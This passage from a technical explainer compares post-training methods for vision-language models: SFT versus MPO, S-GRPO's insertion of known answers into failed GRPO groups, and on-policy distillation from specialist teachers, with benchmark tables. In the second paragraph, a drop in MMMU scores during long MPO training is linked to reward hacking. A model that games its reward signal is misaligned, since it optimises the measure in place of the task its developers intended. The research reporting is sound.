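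The gap between SFT and MPO is larger but hard to interpret. AIME problems contain no images, so they bypass the adapter, R1V2's connector. Training only the adapter should therefore leave AIME scores unchanged, and Chris and colleagues report that this approach produced their best model. The nine-point gap on AIME suggests that the SFT run also altered the language model. If so, the SFT and MPO runs differ in more than the training method.

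Training with MPO for too long can also reduce performance. In one run, the MMMU score peaked at 73.6% after 750 iterations and fell to 68.9% by iteration 2,420. Chris and colleagues link the decline to reward hacking. A higher threshold made preference learning more selective and gave steadier results.

### Known answers inside GRPO groups

Developers can add supervised examples to GRPO instead of running SFT as a separate stage. *S-GRPO* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) does this when every response in a group fails, because such a group provides no learning signal. It replaces the response to which the model gave the lowest probability with the known answer, which gets a reward of 1. In the paper's groups of five, the mean reward becomes 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.4, so the known answer receives an advantage of +2.0 and each failed response −0.5. The update therefore imitates the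 known answer, as SFT would, and also makes the model's own errors less likely. Once the model succeeds by itself, training continues with ordinary GRPO.

Yan and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with image captions, geometry questions and chest X-ray reports. The table gives results for the first two. CIDEr measures how closely a response matches the wording of reference answers, and the MMMU scores measure how much general ability remained after training on each task.

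| Training | Captions, CIDEr | MMMU after captions (%) | Geometry, CIDEr | MMMU after geometry (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 51.2 | 0.27 | 51.2 |
| SFT | 1.02 | 42.4 | 2.31 | 46.7 |
| GRPO | 0.27 | 52.2 | 0.27 | 50.2 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 0.99 | 45.2 | 2.29 | 47.7 |
| S-GRPO | 1.01 | 52.1 | 2.30 | 52.1 |

S-GRPO learned each task about as well as SFT, but without SFT's drop in MMMU scores. GRPO alone barely improved the model, because a response counted as correct only if a judge model rated its similarity to the reference at 0.9 or higher. Adding the known answer to every group, including successful ones, gave nearly the same CIDEr scores but slightly lower MMMU scores.

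These results provide little evidence about reasoning, because all three tasks use direct answers and a high CIDEr score on geometry may mean that the model has learned the expected wording without solving more problems. A reasoning trace is also much longer than a caption, so inserting one from a teacher would add far more text that the model would not have written. When the Huawei team applied an SFT loss to questions that the model had failed in every rollout, the result was 1.5 points worse than with GRPO alone. S-GRPO weights the inserted text differently, and nobody has compared the two approaches on the same traces.

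### Token-by-token feedback from specialist teachers

MMVistaReason ends with on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model corrects a student model's own responses token by token. Its developers first used GSPO to train two copies of the SFT model as specialists, one for real-world tasks such as counting, spatial questions and finding items on a screen, and the other for analytical tasks such as mathematics, science and charts. The student also started from the SFT model. For each question, the relevant specialist processed the student's response and gave probabilities for the 32 tokens it ranked most likely at each position.

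The student then learned to match these probabilities. With $\pi_T$ for the teacher and $\pi_S$ for the student, the developers tried two measures of the difference at each position:

$$D_{\text{forward}}=\sum_v \pi_T(v)\log\frac{\pi_T(v)}{\pi_S(v)} \qquad D_{\text{reverse}}=\sum_v \pi_S(v)\log\frac{\pi_S(v)}{\pi_T(v)}$$

Suppose the student is about to write the angle at A in the triangle problem. It gives "40" and "46" a probability of 0.5 each, while the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The forward measure, which mainly penalises the student for giving low probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher, is 0.37. The reverse measure, which mainly penalises it for giving high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher, is 0.51. Reducing either measure makes "40" more likely at that point, whereas GRPO would give the whole response a single advantage.

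For comparison, the developers also trained one model with GSPO on both kinds of question together. These are the averages for the 9B models:

| 9B model | Real-world tests | Analytical tests | All 15 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 81.6 | 66.1 | 72.3 |
| Real-world specialist | 84.5 | 66.0 | 73.4 |
| Analytical specialist | 81.6 | 68.2 | 73.5 |
| GSPO on both kinds together | 83.0 | 66.6 | 73.2 |
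| Distillation from both specialists | 83.8 | 68.1 | 74.4 |

The distilled model kept most of each specialist's gains. Mixed training did no better overall than training on either kind of question alone, which suggests that the two kinds interfered with each other. The pattern was the same for the 4B models, which scored 71.3% after mixed training and 72.8% after distillation.

The reverse measure worked better for the 9B model and the forward measure for the 4B model, and the headline scores use the better one for each model. Even the worse measure beat mixed training by 1.0 point at both sizes. Distillation used more training, though, because it required training two specialists and then the student. A longer run of mixed GSPO would show how much of the advantage came from the extra training.

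In MMVistaReason, the student and both specialist teachers came from the same SFT checkpoint, so they shared a style from the start. This probably made the teachers' feedback easier to use. When Bousselham and colleagues distilled from a separate text-only model, the method worked only after SFT had made the student's writing resemble the teacher's.
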